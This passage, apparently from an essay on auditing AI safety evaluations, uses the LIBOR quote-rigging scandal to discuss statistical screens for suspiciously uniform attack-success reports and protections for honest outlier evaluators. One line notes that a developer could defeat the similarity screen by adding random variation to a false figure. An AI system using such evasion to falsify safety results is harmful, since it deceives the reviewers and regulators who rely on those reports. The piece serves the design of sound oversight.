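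Barclays submitted unflatteringly high quotes. According to the FSA (2012), then Britain's financial regulator, its three-month dollar quotes were among the four highest, or tied with them, 89% of the time between September 2007 and December 2008. Barclays believed the other banks' quotes were too low, but after Bloomberg asked in an article what was wrong at the bank, managers told the staff who submitted the quotes not to stand out. One submitter agreed to "reluctantly, gradually and artificially get my libors in line with the rest", according to the American regulator CFTC (2012).

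Outside rates could show whether Barclays was right, which comparing the banks with each other could not. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, notes that LIBOR usually lay slightly above a similar rate based on brokers' quotes, but fell as much as 2 percentage points below it after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Bonaldi also estimated from the banks' quotes alone that LIBOR would have been at least 0.25 percentage points higher on average after the collapse if the banks had reported honestly. That estimate relies on assumptions about the banks' costs, including that no bank's costs differed much from the market average for long.

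The outside rates were also imperfect references. *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (2020) warns that borrowing costs estimated from payment records can contain large errors, and that this method produces no estimate when banks stop lending to each other.

Public scrutiny may have changed what banks reported. The New York Fed's *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBORs credibility* (2008) notes that three-month LIBOR rose by 0.17 percentage points in the two days around a *Wall Street Journal* article that questioned the quotes. It was the largest two-day rise since the previous August. Market conditions could explain part of it, but the timing suggests that some banks became less willing to report low figures once outsiders were checking them.

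### Reports that are too alike

If reporters move towards the middle, reviewers can look for results that vary too little. Suppose that eight evaluators each test the same model on 500 fresh requests and count 30, 36, 33, 34, 31, 35, 32 and 34 successful attacks. Chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 5.6, but these counts have a standard deviation of about 2.0. The reviewer adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by the expected variance:

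Σ(count − average)² / expected variance = 28.9 / 30.9 = 0.93

For eight honest evaluators, this statistic should average about 7, because it follows a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom. A value of 0.93 or less would occur only about once in 240 tries, and differences in graders and software would make such a low value even rarer.

A screen of this kind drew attention to LIBOR. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, describes an analysis that she and three colleagues released in August 2008. It found that LIBOR had stayed constant from day to day for many months before the crisis while comparable rates moved, and that most banks gave identical quotes although market prices showed differences between the banks. Official investigations began that October. Abrantes-Metz argues that the screens triggered them, but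 she helped develop the method, and newspaper articles had already made the problem public.

It is hard to say whether the warning about the earlier period was a false alarm. Bonaldi found no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, and healthy banks in a calm market may have had almost identical borrowing costs. But the CFTC found that Barclays traders had been asking for false quotes since at least mid-2005 to profit from their own positions. That finding doesn't establish that the misconduct made the quotes so alike.

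Abrantes-Metz also cites an Italian study in which unusually steady prices correctly identified two known cartels, one in motor fuel and one in baby milk. This is encouraging, but the known cartels don't show how often prices would be just as steady in honest markets.

A test for suspiciously similar results would probably raise many false alarms on safety reports. Evaluators who send the same 500 requests to one model and use the same grader should get similar counts, particularly if they reduce the randomness in its answers. Developers also copy scores from each other's reports. A reviewer would have to rule out both explanations before suspecting anyone of adjusting a result. Abrantes-Metz concedes that cartels can learn to disguise their behaviour but argues that a profitable cartel must still affect the market. A developer could defeat the similarity test more easily by adding a little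 random variation to a false figure.

Hiding the other reports makes it harder to copy them. Since April 2013, LIBOR's administrators have published each bank's quotes only after three months. A safety reviewer could collect every report before releasing any, but evaluators would still know roughly what to aim for if earlier results for the same model were public.

### Honest outliers

The Barclays case also supports the serious objection that screening may punish the first evaluator to find something true. An evaluator that discovers a new jailbreak may report an attack success rate of 30% when everyone else finds 7%. A developer that really improves its safeguards may report 1%. Both results would look like errors, and both organizations could avoid trouble by reporting a more typical rate.

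Barclays is an imperfect example of an honest outlier because it also submitted false quotes, but it did alert the authorities. The FSA later reviewed 97,000 documents for early signs that banks were understating their borrowing costs, and the two clearest indications about a specific bank were phone calls from Barclays itself. A regulator that treated Barclays' high quotes only as a sign of weakness would have missed that they were also evidence about the other banks.

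One reply is to keep flags private until the audit is over, but the findings themselves should not be withheld. If an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, the developer and the government need to know immediately, even if the result later proves wrong.

Reviewers can also audit results flagged as unusually unflattering in the same way as those flagged as unusually flattering. Asking an evaluator with an unflattering result about its method, as suggested earlier, takes less work and may be enough to uncover a faulty grader. But it can't confirm a real danger, so the majority's reassuring figure might stand. Equal treatment takes more work. In the earlier example of 200 reports, a 5% rule wrongly flagged about 9.5 sound reports, and adding an equally strict rule in the other direction would roughly double that number.

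Credit for confirmed outliers would give evaluators a reason to accept the burden of an audit. If a flag places a burden *W* on an honest evaluator and the audit confirms a true outlier with probability *q*, the credit must be worth more than *W*/*q* to outweigh the burden on average. That threshold is 1.25 times the burden when *q* is 80% and twice the burden when *q* is 50%. The credit could be public recognition or further paid work, but evaluators should receive it only after confirmation, or it would reward sensational mistakes.

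These replies all fail if the auditor assumes the majority is right. An auditor who repeated the 30% test with everyone else's lenient grader might get 7% and reject a true discovery. The auditor needs human grading or a reference model to judge the outlier fairly. In September 2007, Barclays' quotes looked too high compared with other banks' quotes, but one of Barclays' own submitters said its quotes were below the rates lenders were actually offering.
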